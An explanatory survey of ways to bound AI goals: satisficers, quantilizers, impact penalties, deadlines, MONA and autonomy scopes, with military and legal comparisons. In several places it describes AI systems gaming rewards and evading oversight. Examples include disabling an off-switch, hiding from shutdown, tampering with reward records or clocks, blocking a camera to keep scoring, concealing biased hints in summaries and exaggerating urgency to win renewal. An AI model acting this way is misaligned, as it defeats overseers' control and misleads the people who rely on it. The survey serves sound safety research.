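| A 1 in 1 billion chance of 10 billion | 10 | 0.000000009 |

An agent that accepts any plan with an expected result of at least nine paperclips can choose any plan in the table, including the absurd gamble in the last row. An agent that maximises the capped number of paperclips takes the first plan instead. But it still prefers any plan that makes nine paperclips slightly more certain, so it checks its work more than it needs to.

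Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, uses the first rule, because an agent that follows it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. He then argues that such an agent may not stay that way. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected value, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. By the standard of the goal U, a world with a maximiser in it is therefore expected to go at least as well:

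E[U if a maximiser pursues U] ≥ E[U if a satisficer pursues U]

A satisficer that has found a complicated plan to meet its threshold could also meet it by turning itself into a maximiser. This may be easier for an AI that can rewrite its own code. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others penalise an agent for being a maximiser, and such cases could be common if people try to switch maximisers off.

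Several readers replied that an agent already above its threshold has no motive to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser is enough to meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not be. One reader gave the example of Sally, who wants an expected prize of nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, he gives her ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and could expect nine, so she has to change before the game starts to meet her threshold.

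The example is less damaging than it looks, because Sally only has to commit to refusing the first prize and would still be a satisficer at the next game show. Another reader noted that an agent that chooses whole strategies in advance makes this commitment without rewriting anything.

Adding a rule that the agent must stay above its threshold for ever makes things worse. Armstrong points out that an agent could obey the rule by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it would then receive no information that could lower its estimate.

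Armstrong's inequality shows that a satisficer has no reason to refuse to become a maximiser, though not that it wants to become one. This is still a problem, because a satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so its safety depends on the order of its search. Building a maximiser to do the work is a short, simple plan that a capable agent might find early. McNamara's threshold for assured destruction likewise gave him no reason to prefer a smaller force, and he relied on the cost of missiles to limit its size.

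### Aspirations

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research on agents that meet constraints, called aspirations, instead of maximising anything. An aspiration might be for a factory to make 12 paperclips on average. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for such agents.

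The agent works out which averages it could still reach after each possible action, then sets a suitable aspiration for the next step. Suppose it aims to make 12 paperclips on average and starts a machine that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good machine can make between 10 and 40 paperclips and a poor one between 5 and 12. The agent can plan to make 14 with a good machine and 10 with a poor one, which averages 12. It repeats the calculation at every later step. The algorithm guarantees that the agent meets the aspiration on average, even when the goal covers several quantities, such as paperclips, electricity and scrap.

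Usually many courses of action meet the same aspiration. A simple satisficer takes any of them, whereas the agent that Dima and colleagues propose chooses among them using rules of thumb about safety. For example, it might prefer actions that it can easily undo. It also has a reason not to build a maximiser, because a factory that makes a million paperclips misses an aspiration of 12 as badly as one that makes none.

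The guarantee alone does little to ensure safety. A gamble with an even chance of 0 and 24 paperclips also averages 12. Choosing at random among all the courses that meet an aspiration would be safe only if the dangerous ones were rare, and nobody can assume that in general. The protection therefore comes mostly from the safety rules. The aspiration helps by leaving the agent several acceptable courses, so it can use those rules to choose among them.

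### Targets that the agent can overshoot

Pihlakas, one of the researchers whose *BioBlue* tests caught language models driving a level far past its target, has proposed that AI goals should work more like a living body's needs for warmth, food and rest. In the proposal, each aim has a target, t, and the agent tries to keep down the sum of the squared distances from the targets:

(x₁ − t₁)² + (x₂ − t₂)² + …

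With two targets of 100, leaving one level at 120 and the other at 100 gives a penalty of 400, while leaving both at 110 gives only 200. Squaring therefore directs the agent to whichever level is furthest from its target. Surpluses are penalised too, so the agent has a reason not to make a 101st paperclip, and it can stop once every level is on target.

But a squared penalty gives an uncertain agent more to do. If x is uncertain, the average penalty is

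(average of x − t)² + variance of x

where the variance measures how widely x may stray from its average. An AI whose bin holds 100 paperclips on average still pays for the chance that a thief will take some. It can lower the penalty by controlling anything that makes the number vary, including thieves and cleaners, so the fortress round the bin comes back. A penalty that starts only outside a tolerated range would weaken this motive, although the agent would still want to be surer of staying inside the range.

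Pihlakas relies on the agent's other aims to keep it from extending its fortress forever. At some point another wall brings so little benefit that the agent does better to pursue one of those aims instead. He wants safety measures to have the same diminishing returns, because an AI with a strict enough safety rule might use up every resource it could get to prove that it had never harmed anyone.

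The problem of the lazy AI that hands its work to an industrious copy arises here too. An agent with balanced aims could attend to its other targets while a copy without those aims built the fortress. Pihlakas answers that making a copy has consequences, and that the agent should count the copy's actions as its own. An agent with a target for forest cover then has a reason not to launch a copy that will pave the forest. This is a good answer for harms that the agent can foresee and that some target covers, but it doesn't protect anything for which the designers set no target.

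### Diminishing value for resources

Computing power and money have no obvious target amount, since more is nearly always useful. Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs makes each additional unit worth less to the system than the last. How much this helps depends on how quickly the value falls.

Suppose a successful takeover would give an AI resources worth $10³⁰, and a failed one would leave it with almost nothing. The table shows the guaranteed amount people would have to offer the AI to make cooperation equally attractive. In the second column, every dollar counts the same. In the third, every doubling of its wealth counts the same, and failure leaves it with one dollar. In the last, the value of x dollars is 1 − e^(−x/s), which levels off and never exceeds 1, and s is $10 million.

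| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Every dollar counts the same | Every doubling counts the same | Value levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10²⁹ | $1,000 | $1.1 million |
| 50% | $5 × 10²⁹ | $1,000 trillion | $6.9 million |
| 99% | about $10³⁰ | $5 × 10²⁹ | $46 million |

The third column shows an AI that values every doubling equally. It is risk-averse by any normal standard, and a very small payment would satisfy it while its chances are poor, but at even odds it would want almost nine years of the world's present output. When the prize is astronomically large, diminishing value alone doesn't make an AI easy to satisfy. The value also has to level off at an amount that people can afford to pay.

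Risk aversion also gives an AI a stronger reason to protect what it has. Suppose the AI in the last column already owns $20 million and has a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it. The average loss is $200,000, but the AI would pay up to about $620,000 to remove the risk. Risk aversion has made it less interested in conquest but given it a security objective. This is probably an improvement, because the AI counts the money it spends on protection and stops when the cost is too high. But its owners should expect it to care about being robbed or switched off.

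### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a quantilizer, an agent that partly imitates and partly maximises. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected value, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random.

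Suppose port officers normally pick the day's plan at random from a million options. One option, mining the harbour entrance, scores best for keeping attackers out because whoever designed the score forgot about merchant ships. A maximiser always chooses it, while the officers choose it one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top-scoring 1%, which is 10,000 plans, so it chooses the mines one time in 10,000.

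A quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, no matter which harms the designer overlooked. The table applies this limit to ordinary behaviour with a 1 in 1 million chance of disaster at each decision. The last column gives the average quality of the quantilizer's choice, in standard deviations above the ordinary average, assuming that the quality of ordinary actions follows a bell curve.

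| q | Highest chance of disaster per decision | Highest chance over 10,000 independent decisions | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.4 |

A hundredfold increase in a tiny risk can add up to a serious one over 10,000 decisions, which software can make in an afternoon. Each tenfold cut in q also multiplies the risk by ten but improves quality less than the previous cut did. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys problems in the theory of AI agents, compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

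The third column also assumes that each decision carries its own separate risk, but some disasters need several steps. Suppose one requires three unusual actions in a row, and a person takes each of them one time in 1,000. People then cause the disaster one time in a billion. If all three actions score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take each of them one time in ten and cause the disaster one time in 1,000, a million times as often. This helps show why MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by choosing a whole policy at once. But a person who makes 10,000 decisions already has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, so quantilizing over whole runs with q = 0.01 would give a bound of 100 per cent, which is no protection.

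Quantilizers are less vulnerable than satisficers to Armstrong's argument that building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice. If people hardly ever build maximisers, a quantilizer that imitates people will hardly ever build one either. But programmers write optimising software all the time, so a quantilizer that imitates programmers might well build some. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own method when it improves itself or builds a new agent.

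It is also unclear where a trustworthy distribution would come from. A designer who has none might treat all possible actions as equally likely, which removes most of the protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* considers quantilizers as well as satisficers. At the fork, one path leads to a single end state and the other to a choice of three. A quantilizer that starts from four equally likely end states goes towards the three in three cases out of four, just as the maximiser does, whatever the value of q.

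### When imitation is better

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Carey splits an action's value into the part the designer specified and the part she left out. If ordinary behaviour loses k on average through the omitted part, a quantilizer loses at most k/q. This bound requires that the omitted part can be far worse than she expected but not far better. If it could also be enormously good, the quantilizer might lose value by making a rare, very good outcome even rarer, and only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

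*When to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same analysis, justifies trusting demonstrations on the grounds that a teacher may forget to mention some mistakes but shouldn't often make them herself. The method beats imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average. If the best actions are hardly better than the rest, the agent takes on extra risk for little gain.

Carey tested the idea on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car is meant to reach a finishing line but earns points for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot is meant to hop forwards but earns points for leaning forwards. The third is a pinball game in which a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

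The agents that maximised the flawed scores all exploited them. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers did better than these agents in every game. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the plain imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games. Pinball was the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

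These tests are small. At q = 0.01, the best fraction of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. The tests support choosing a quantilizer over a maximiser when the score is flawed, but they give much weaker support for choosing a quantilizer over an agent that simply copies people.

Developers already use a related but looser method. When they train language models on human feedback, they usually penalise the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, as a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes. The penalty measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, on a logarithmic scale, of how much more likely the new model is than the old one to produce the new model's outputs.

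Divergence, the usual measure of how far a model has drifted from its original behaviour, is an average, so it can stay low even when one dangerous action becomes much more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 and raises the probability of a 1 in 1 million disaster to at most 1 in 10,000. A model that causes the disaster one time in ten and otherwise behaves exactly as before has a divergence of only about 1.1, although it is at least a thousand times as likely to cause the disaster as the quantilizer.

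### Charging for side effects

The port officer could stop buying boats once she counted their cost. An impact penalty similarly reduces an AI's reward for the changes it makes to the world. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures those changes by how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals, which can be random. Breaking a vase spoils every goal that involves the vase, so the agent may avoid breaking it even if nobody mentioned vases.

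The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task itself. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get from the i-th extra goal if it took action a and then pursued that goal. ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

In an invented example, a robot earns 1 for clearing a path that a crate is blocking. If it does nothing, it could still earn 10, 8 and 6 from three other goals. If it shoves the crate into a corner, where it will stick, it could earn only 4, 8 and 3 from them. The total change is 9 out of 24, or 0.375. Multiplying this by a penalty weight, λ, of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.25, so the shove is worth 0.75. Rolling the crate aside takes longer and earns 0.95, but it doesn't affect the other goals and so has no penalty. The robot therefore rolls the crate.

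The formula penalises gains as well as losses. An AI about to be switched off would gain a great deal by hiding, since it could then achieve almost any goal. If only losses counted, hiding would not be penalised. Counting gains also penalises power-seeking, because Turner defines power as the ability to achieve many different goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the aim as "conservative agency", in which the agent pursues its main reward while preserving its ability to pursue others.

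### Compared with what

The penalty measures change from a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline gives the agent new incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and so has a reason to prevent them.

An impact penalty that compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted can lead the agent to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so the robot is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

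Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They tested several versions in five small grid worlds, each with its own trap.

| Version | Leaves the crate movable | Avoids a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing at that moment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
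| The starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Only losses penalised | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The version in the first row looks several steps ahead. A simpler version without a model of the future disabled the off-switch, because the effect of doing so comes later. Measured at that moment, disabling the switch instead of waiting changes the agent's ability to stay on by only one step's reward. The full difference between staying on and shutting down is 250 times as large at the discount rate in these tests. An agent could escape most of the penalty in the same way by making its largest changes through slow processes.

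The comparison also works only if doing nothing is harmless. A robot beside a crate can safely do nothing, but a pilot in mid-flight can't, and neither can a port officer whose guards leave their posts unless she renews their orders.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a much larger game in which living cells spread and die in easily disrupted patterns. The agent earns points for building or clearing some cells but is not told to leave the green ones alone. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

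| Task | Reward | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

One randomly generated extra goal was enough to produce these results. In two tasks, the agent with the penalty earned a higher reward, perhaps because the penalty also helped it learn. But the agent still did considerable damage, and an agent can do harm while it is learning. The agent's behaviour was also sensitive to the weight λ. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

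The original method doesn't specify how to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts a similar weight during use, raising it after each harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones, so that the long-run rate of harm approaches a chosen target. This suits harms that people can notice and survive, but the adjustment comes too late for a disaster that happens only once.

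### How much optimisation is too much

Every method so far requires somebody to set a number: a threshold, a target, the point where value levels off, q or λ. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can find the safe setting beforehand. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer's objective is only a rough measure of what she wants, and training never achieves even that objective exactly. Stronger optimisation picks out actions with extremely high scores, some of which are high only because the measure is wrong.

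Whether this ruins the result depends on how the largest errors in the measure compare with the largest real successes. If the errors are larger, more optimisation eventually becomes useless or harmful. Otherwise it keeps helping. To know which case applies, the developer would have to compare the measure with her true goal, which she cannot write down. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation in principle. Developers might, for example, stop training early or restrict the model's size.

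A quantilizer illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the true value of ordinary plans follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measure scores these plans correctly but gives its highest score to one rare plan, which exploits a loophole and has a true value of −100.

| q | True value if 1 plan in 10,000 uses the loophole | True value if 1 plan in 1 million does |
|---|---|---|
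| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 | −100 | 2.9 |
| 0.00001 | −100 | −5.9 |

As q shrinks, the measured score keeps rising until the agent picks the loophole every time, so a designer who watches only the score sees steady improvement. The best of these settings for q is 0.1 in one case and 0.001 in the other. Testing would help only a little. With the rarer loophole and q at 0.01, a tester who examined 1,000 of the agent's choices would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the loophole at least once.

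Maier and colleagues make a strong case for having some limit, but their reasoning also makes any particular limit hard to defend, because a developer can't show that she has stopped short of a breaking point nobody can locate. The mathematical results behind the argument also cover only certain families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a plausible default. A developer can leave a wide margin, but she can't judge it as McNamara's planners could judge theirs, from a table of what each force would destroy.

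A wide safety margin means giving up benefits. An AI that settles for a threshold forgoes any gains above it, which is a serious loss when it is making vaccines rather than paperclips. A risk-averse AI that invests for its owner may turn down a research project with a 10 per cent chance of an enormous pay-off, even when the owner would gladly take the risk. The impact penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so it would penalise curing a common disease, because a cure would alter what almost everyone can do.

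The drawback is clearest for the quantilizer, because the factor 1/q applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. If a human chemist would think of a new drug one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates her will think of it at most one time in 10,000. The quantilizer's owner can improve those odds by lowering q, and has a reason to do so if a competitor already has.

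## Limits on time, place and authority in mission orders

A deadline is easier to set than a safe level of optimisation, because anyone can tell when it has passed. An order can also limit where an agent may act and what it may do without asking. These limits restrict the time, territory or permission the agent has to pursue its goal, without changing the goal itself.

### Ten minutes, or as soon as possible

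Suppose an AI must deliver a quart of milk within ten minutes, and it values success at 1 and failure at 0. It hands over the milk in the sixth minute. For the next four minutes it still has a reason to check what it delivered, because if it brought cream by mistake, it could run back to the shop. After the deadline it has no reason to check, even if it is still unsure whether it succeeded, because it can no longer change the result.

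The order to deliver the milk as soon as possible has no such cut-off. Suppose the milk's value halves with every ten minutes of delay. After an hour, a delivery is still worth 1/64 of its original value. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the first delivery went wrong, an AI that could find and correct the mistake then would gain about 16 millionths of that value on average. A day later the gain is far too small to matter to a person, but it is still above zero.

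The AI has no motive to stop once the deadline in its order has passed. The order therefore has to specify what the AI does then, such as handing back its access and shutting down.

The AI also has to be sure of the time. If it thinks there is a 1 in 1 million chance that its clock is fast and the ten minutes aren't over, checking has a small value again. If the order refers to a particular clock, the AI could turn that clock back. The owner can avoid both problems by cutting off the AI's access from outside, provided the AI can't prevent it.

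A deadline does not restrict what a system does before it arrives. In the ten minutes a person might take to walk to a shop, software can send millions of messages, so a fast system may also need a limit on its actions or its computing time.

### Rewards that stop at the door

Designers can also build a short horizon into the way an agent learns. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends. At step j of an episode with m steps, the agent tries to maximise

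E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ]

which is the expected sum of the rewards left in that episode. The sum has no term for the next one.

While the door is closed, no information leaves the room. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards are fixed. Taking over the world would therefore earn it no reward, even if it knew how. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence.

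The sealed room matters as much as the short horizon, because an agent with an internet connection could use the first half of an episode to take control of the machine that records its rewards and the second half to collect high rewards.

The agent learns partly from a human mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions. It calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and less often over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the descriptions of the world the agent considers include a correct one. Making that likely requires so many descriptions that no real computer could run the algorithm.

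An agent that learns from experience could also wrongly conclude that its reward is whatever the operator's files show a week later. This theory would fit everything the agent has seen and would give it a reason to tamper with the files. Cohen and colleagues design the agent's initial beliefs so that theories like this should lose credibility over time, but this requires a further assumption about how much memory such theories need.

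Even if all of this works, it only makes the agent unambitious, and the agent may still give harmful answers. Suppose the operator asks for a cancer treatment. An answer that impresses her before she leaves earns the full reward, whether or not the treatment harms patients a year later, so the agent has no incentive to cause or avoid that harm.

### Approval in place of results

Few jobs fit inside a sealed room. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for more ordinary training in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In normal reinforcement learning, an agent learns to value an action at step t by all the rewards that follow it:

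rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A MONA agent learns only from

rₜ + A(sₜ, aₜ)

where A is an overseer's rating of how promising action a looks in state s. The overseer thinks about the future, and the agent tries only to do well at the present step. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that pays off later, because the later reward never counts towards the earlier action.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, and it earned its reward if the program passed those tests. Normal training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. The MONA training method instead rewarded the tests according to an overseer's judgement, without credit for passing them later, and the model kept writing useful ones. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. The reward favoured decisions biased by nationality but penalised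 any open mention of nationality. Normal training taught the model to hide hints about nationality in its summaries, but MONA did not.

The last experiment is the most relevant to the problem of stopping. An agent in a small grid world earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. Its designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. The normally trained agent learned to block the camera with a box and then keep pushing boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box and the episode ended, because blocking the camera earns no reward at that step and the overseer disapproves of it.

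In all these tasks, the researchers knew the trick in advance and the agent needed only a few steps to carry it out. The results show that the method removes the targeted incentive, but they give little idea of how it would work on a job that takes weeks.

MONA gives up plans whose merits the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. An overseer who shared their opinion would have trained the program not to play it. She can't solve this by waiting to see whether a strange move wins, because rewarding the agent for results would again encourage it to fake them. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that fits into a single step.

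A port officer under this system would earn promotion for plans her superiors found sensible, rather than for years without an attack. She would have less reason to hide incidents, but she would also be less likely to earn promotion for a good idea her superiors didn't understand.

### Haste, renewal and what stays behind

A deadline can push an AI towards a riskier method. Suppose an AI can choose between a safe method that takes five hours and works 99 per cent of the time and a shortcut that takes one hour, works 60 per cent of the time and may damage a neighbouring system that its goal doesn't cover. With six hours left, it chooses the safe method. With four hours left, the safe method can't finish in time, so it takes the shortcut. The deadline rules out the safe method in much the same way as blocking an official procedure, and *Instrumental Choices* found that models were much more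 likely to break the rules when the official procedure was blocked. In the nuclear games of *AI Arms and Influence*, a model that was restrained in open-ended games escalated sharply as a deadline approached.

Human commanders have also kept attacking until a deadline. The armistice that ended the First World War was signed shortly after five in the morning on 11 November 1918 and took effect at eleven. In the hours between, some commanders attacked ground that they could have occupied peacefully soon afterwards. The historian Joseph Persico estimated that about 2,700 men died on the Western Front that day.

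An order can reduce both haste and endless checking by letting the value of completing a task fall gradually to zero at a fixed time. Haste is more likely if the value drops to zero suddenly, and endless checking if it never reaches zero. An order to fetch milk, for example, might give full value to delivery within ten minutes, less and less after that, and none after thirty.

Renewal also weakens a deadline. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 46 years later. The UN Security Council sent its Interim Force to Lebanon in 1978 for six months and then kept extending the mandate.

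Because the Lebanon mandate had an end date, the mission needed the Council's agreement to continue, even when renewal was routine. This gave opponents of the mission leverage. In August 2025, 47 years after the mission began, the United States pressed for an end and the Council extended the mandate for the last time, to 31 December 2026. Under an open-ended mandate, the mission would have continued until the Council agreed to stop it, and any of the five permanent members could have vetoed that decision.

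The danger with a time limit on an AI agent is that its owner will extend it every week without reviewing the work. An agent that benefits from renewal also has a reason to make its unfinished work sound urgent, so it helps if the person deciding gets a report from someone other than the agent.

Some effects also outlast the mission. A minefield stays dangerous after the soldiers who laid it have gone home. A 1996 protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits this for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At most one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that at most one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The rule sets an amount, a duration and a degree of certainty, so an engineer can tell when she has met it. An AI agent can similarly leave behind a scheduled program, a copied password or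 a second agent, and a deadline for the first agent doesn't remove them.

### End states and wars without a date

Under American joint doctrine, which applies to all the armed services, planners are supposed to decide before an operation begins how it should end. An end state is the set of conditions that must exist for the commander's objectives to be met. Termination criteria are the standards an operation must meet before it can end, and the president or the secretary of defence approves them.

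Whether this helps depends on the conditions. On 15 January 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed a directive with four aims for the war against Iraq: to get Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, restore Kuwait's government, protect American citizens abroad, and promote the security and stability of the Persian Gulf. The ground war achieved the first two in about a hundred hours. The fourth is a security objective that no battle could complete. American aircraft kept patrolling over Iraq until the next war began in 2003.

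The law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 has even less of an end point. It authorises the president to use force against those he determines were responsible for the attacks or harboured the people who were. The stated purpose is to prevent "any future acts" of international terrorism by them against the United States, which would require reducing the risk to zero. The law names no country, sets no end date and doesn't define victory. Barbara Lee, the only member of Congress to vote against it, warned of "an open-ended war with neither an exit strategy nor a focused target".

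By 2016 presidents had cited the 2001 authorisation for the use of military force for actions in 14 countries, according to a count prepared for Congress. They had extended it to "associated forces", a phrase the law doesn't contain, and to groups that did not exist in 2001. In December 2025 Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for wars with Iraq but left the 2001 law in force.

The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force has no expiry date, which has made it very hard to end against a president's wishes. Congress would have to pass a repeal and then override a veto with a two-thirds majority in both chambers, whereas a law with an expiry date would lapse if either chamber declined to renew it. Supporters of the law reasonably worried that, with an expiry date, deadlock in Congress could let it lapse while al-Qaeda was still planning attacks, since nobody knew in 2001 how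 long the group would last.

A fixed limit also has to be enforced. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal. When the 60 days ran out during the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" because it involved no ground troops and little risk to Americans, and the bombing continued until October. The administration claimed to be within the limit by interpreting one word narrowly, much as an AI agent might claim to be within its scope by describing a forbidden transfer as approved.

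### Time and area limits on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, so its limits must be built into the machine or written into the orders for its use. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing that gives enough confidence that such a weapon will complete each engagement within a time frame and area consistent with its commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must break off the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

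The directive gives the weapon a time limit, a boundary and a default action, but the commander has to set the actual time and area. These limits apply to each engagement, not to the length of the deployment, so an automatic gun could stand on a quay for twenty years as long as every burst of fire was short and inside the permitted area. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons, although both can easily outlast a mission.

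Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. An exception covers weapons that defend a manned installation against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. A system that shoots down drones over the port would qualify, but not if the officer sent it to hunt for people on the far shore. The exception is reasonable because there is no time to convene three officials once a drone is in the air, but it means that defending a site, a task with no end point, gets the lightest review.

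In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that he was concerned that a rushed revision might shorten testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force.

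The armed forces have rewritten their targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a version approved in April describes future AI systems that start actions under human monitoring, and suggests that fast wars may require full autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should count as a weapon system. A time limit on each drone's flight does not stop this software from continuing to supply targets.

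Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies use them. It also wants human supervisors to be able to switch these weapons off.

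Governments have discussed such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. At the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November, countries agreed only to spend two more years developing an instrument, and a group of experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it.

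About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Campaigners quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* accused the conference of putting off the problem for two more years. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, since the talks now at least have an instrument to produce and a deadline. But if the experts have produced nothing by 2028, the easiest course will be to extend the talks again.

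### Limits written for AI agents

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined generals who let a machine learn war from games, since nobody has enough experience of nuclear war to teach it directly. The programmers would have to give it a formal criterion of victory. Wiener warned that if this criterion differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival.

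Wiener's machine has a bounded goal and can detect when it has won, but a clear end point is no protection if it is the wrong one. Wiener also pointed out that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so they must get its purpose right beforehand. Limits on time and authority make this requirement less strict, because they give people a chance to notice a mistake before the machine has gone very far.

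The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, applies this idea to agents that work for long periods. It requires an agent to work within a scope of autonomy shared with the people it assists. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including time and money spent, and when the agent must pause for approval. The agent may not widen its own scope or create helpers with a wider one. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, a time or condition at which the agent stops unless someone explicitly extends it.

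The timer addresses the problem of the eleventh minute by making the agent stop by default. The rule about helpers addresses the objection that a lazy AI could hand its work to an industrious copy. But the timer may be a condition instead of a time, and a condition such as "when the port is secure" would bring back the original problem of an unbounded goal. The agent can also infer the scope from context, so a user who never mentions a limit may not know what scope the agent has inferred.

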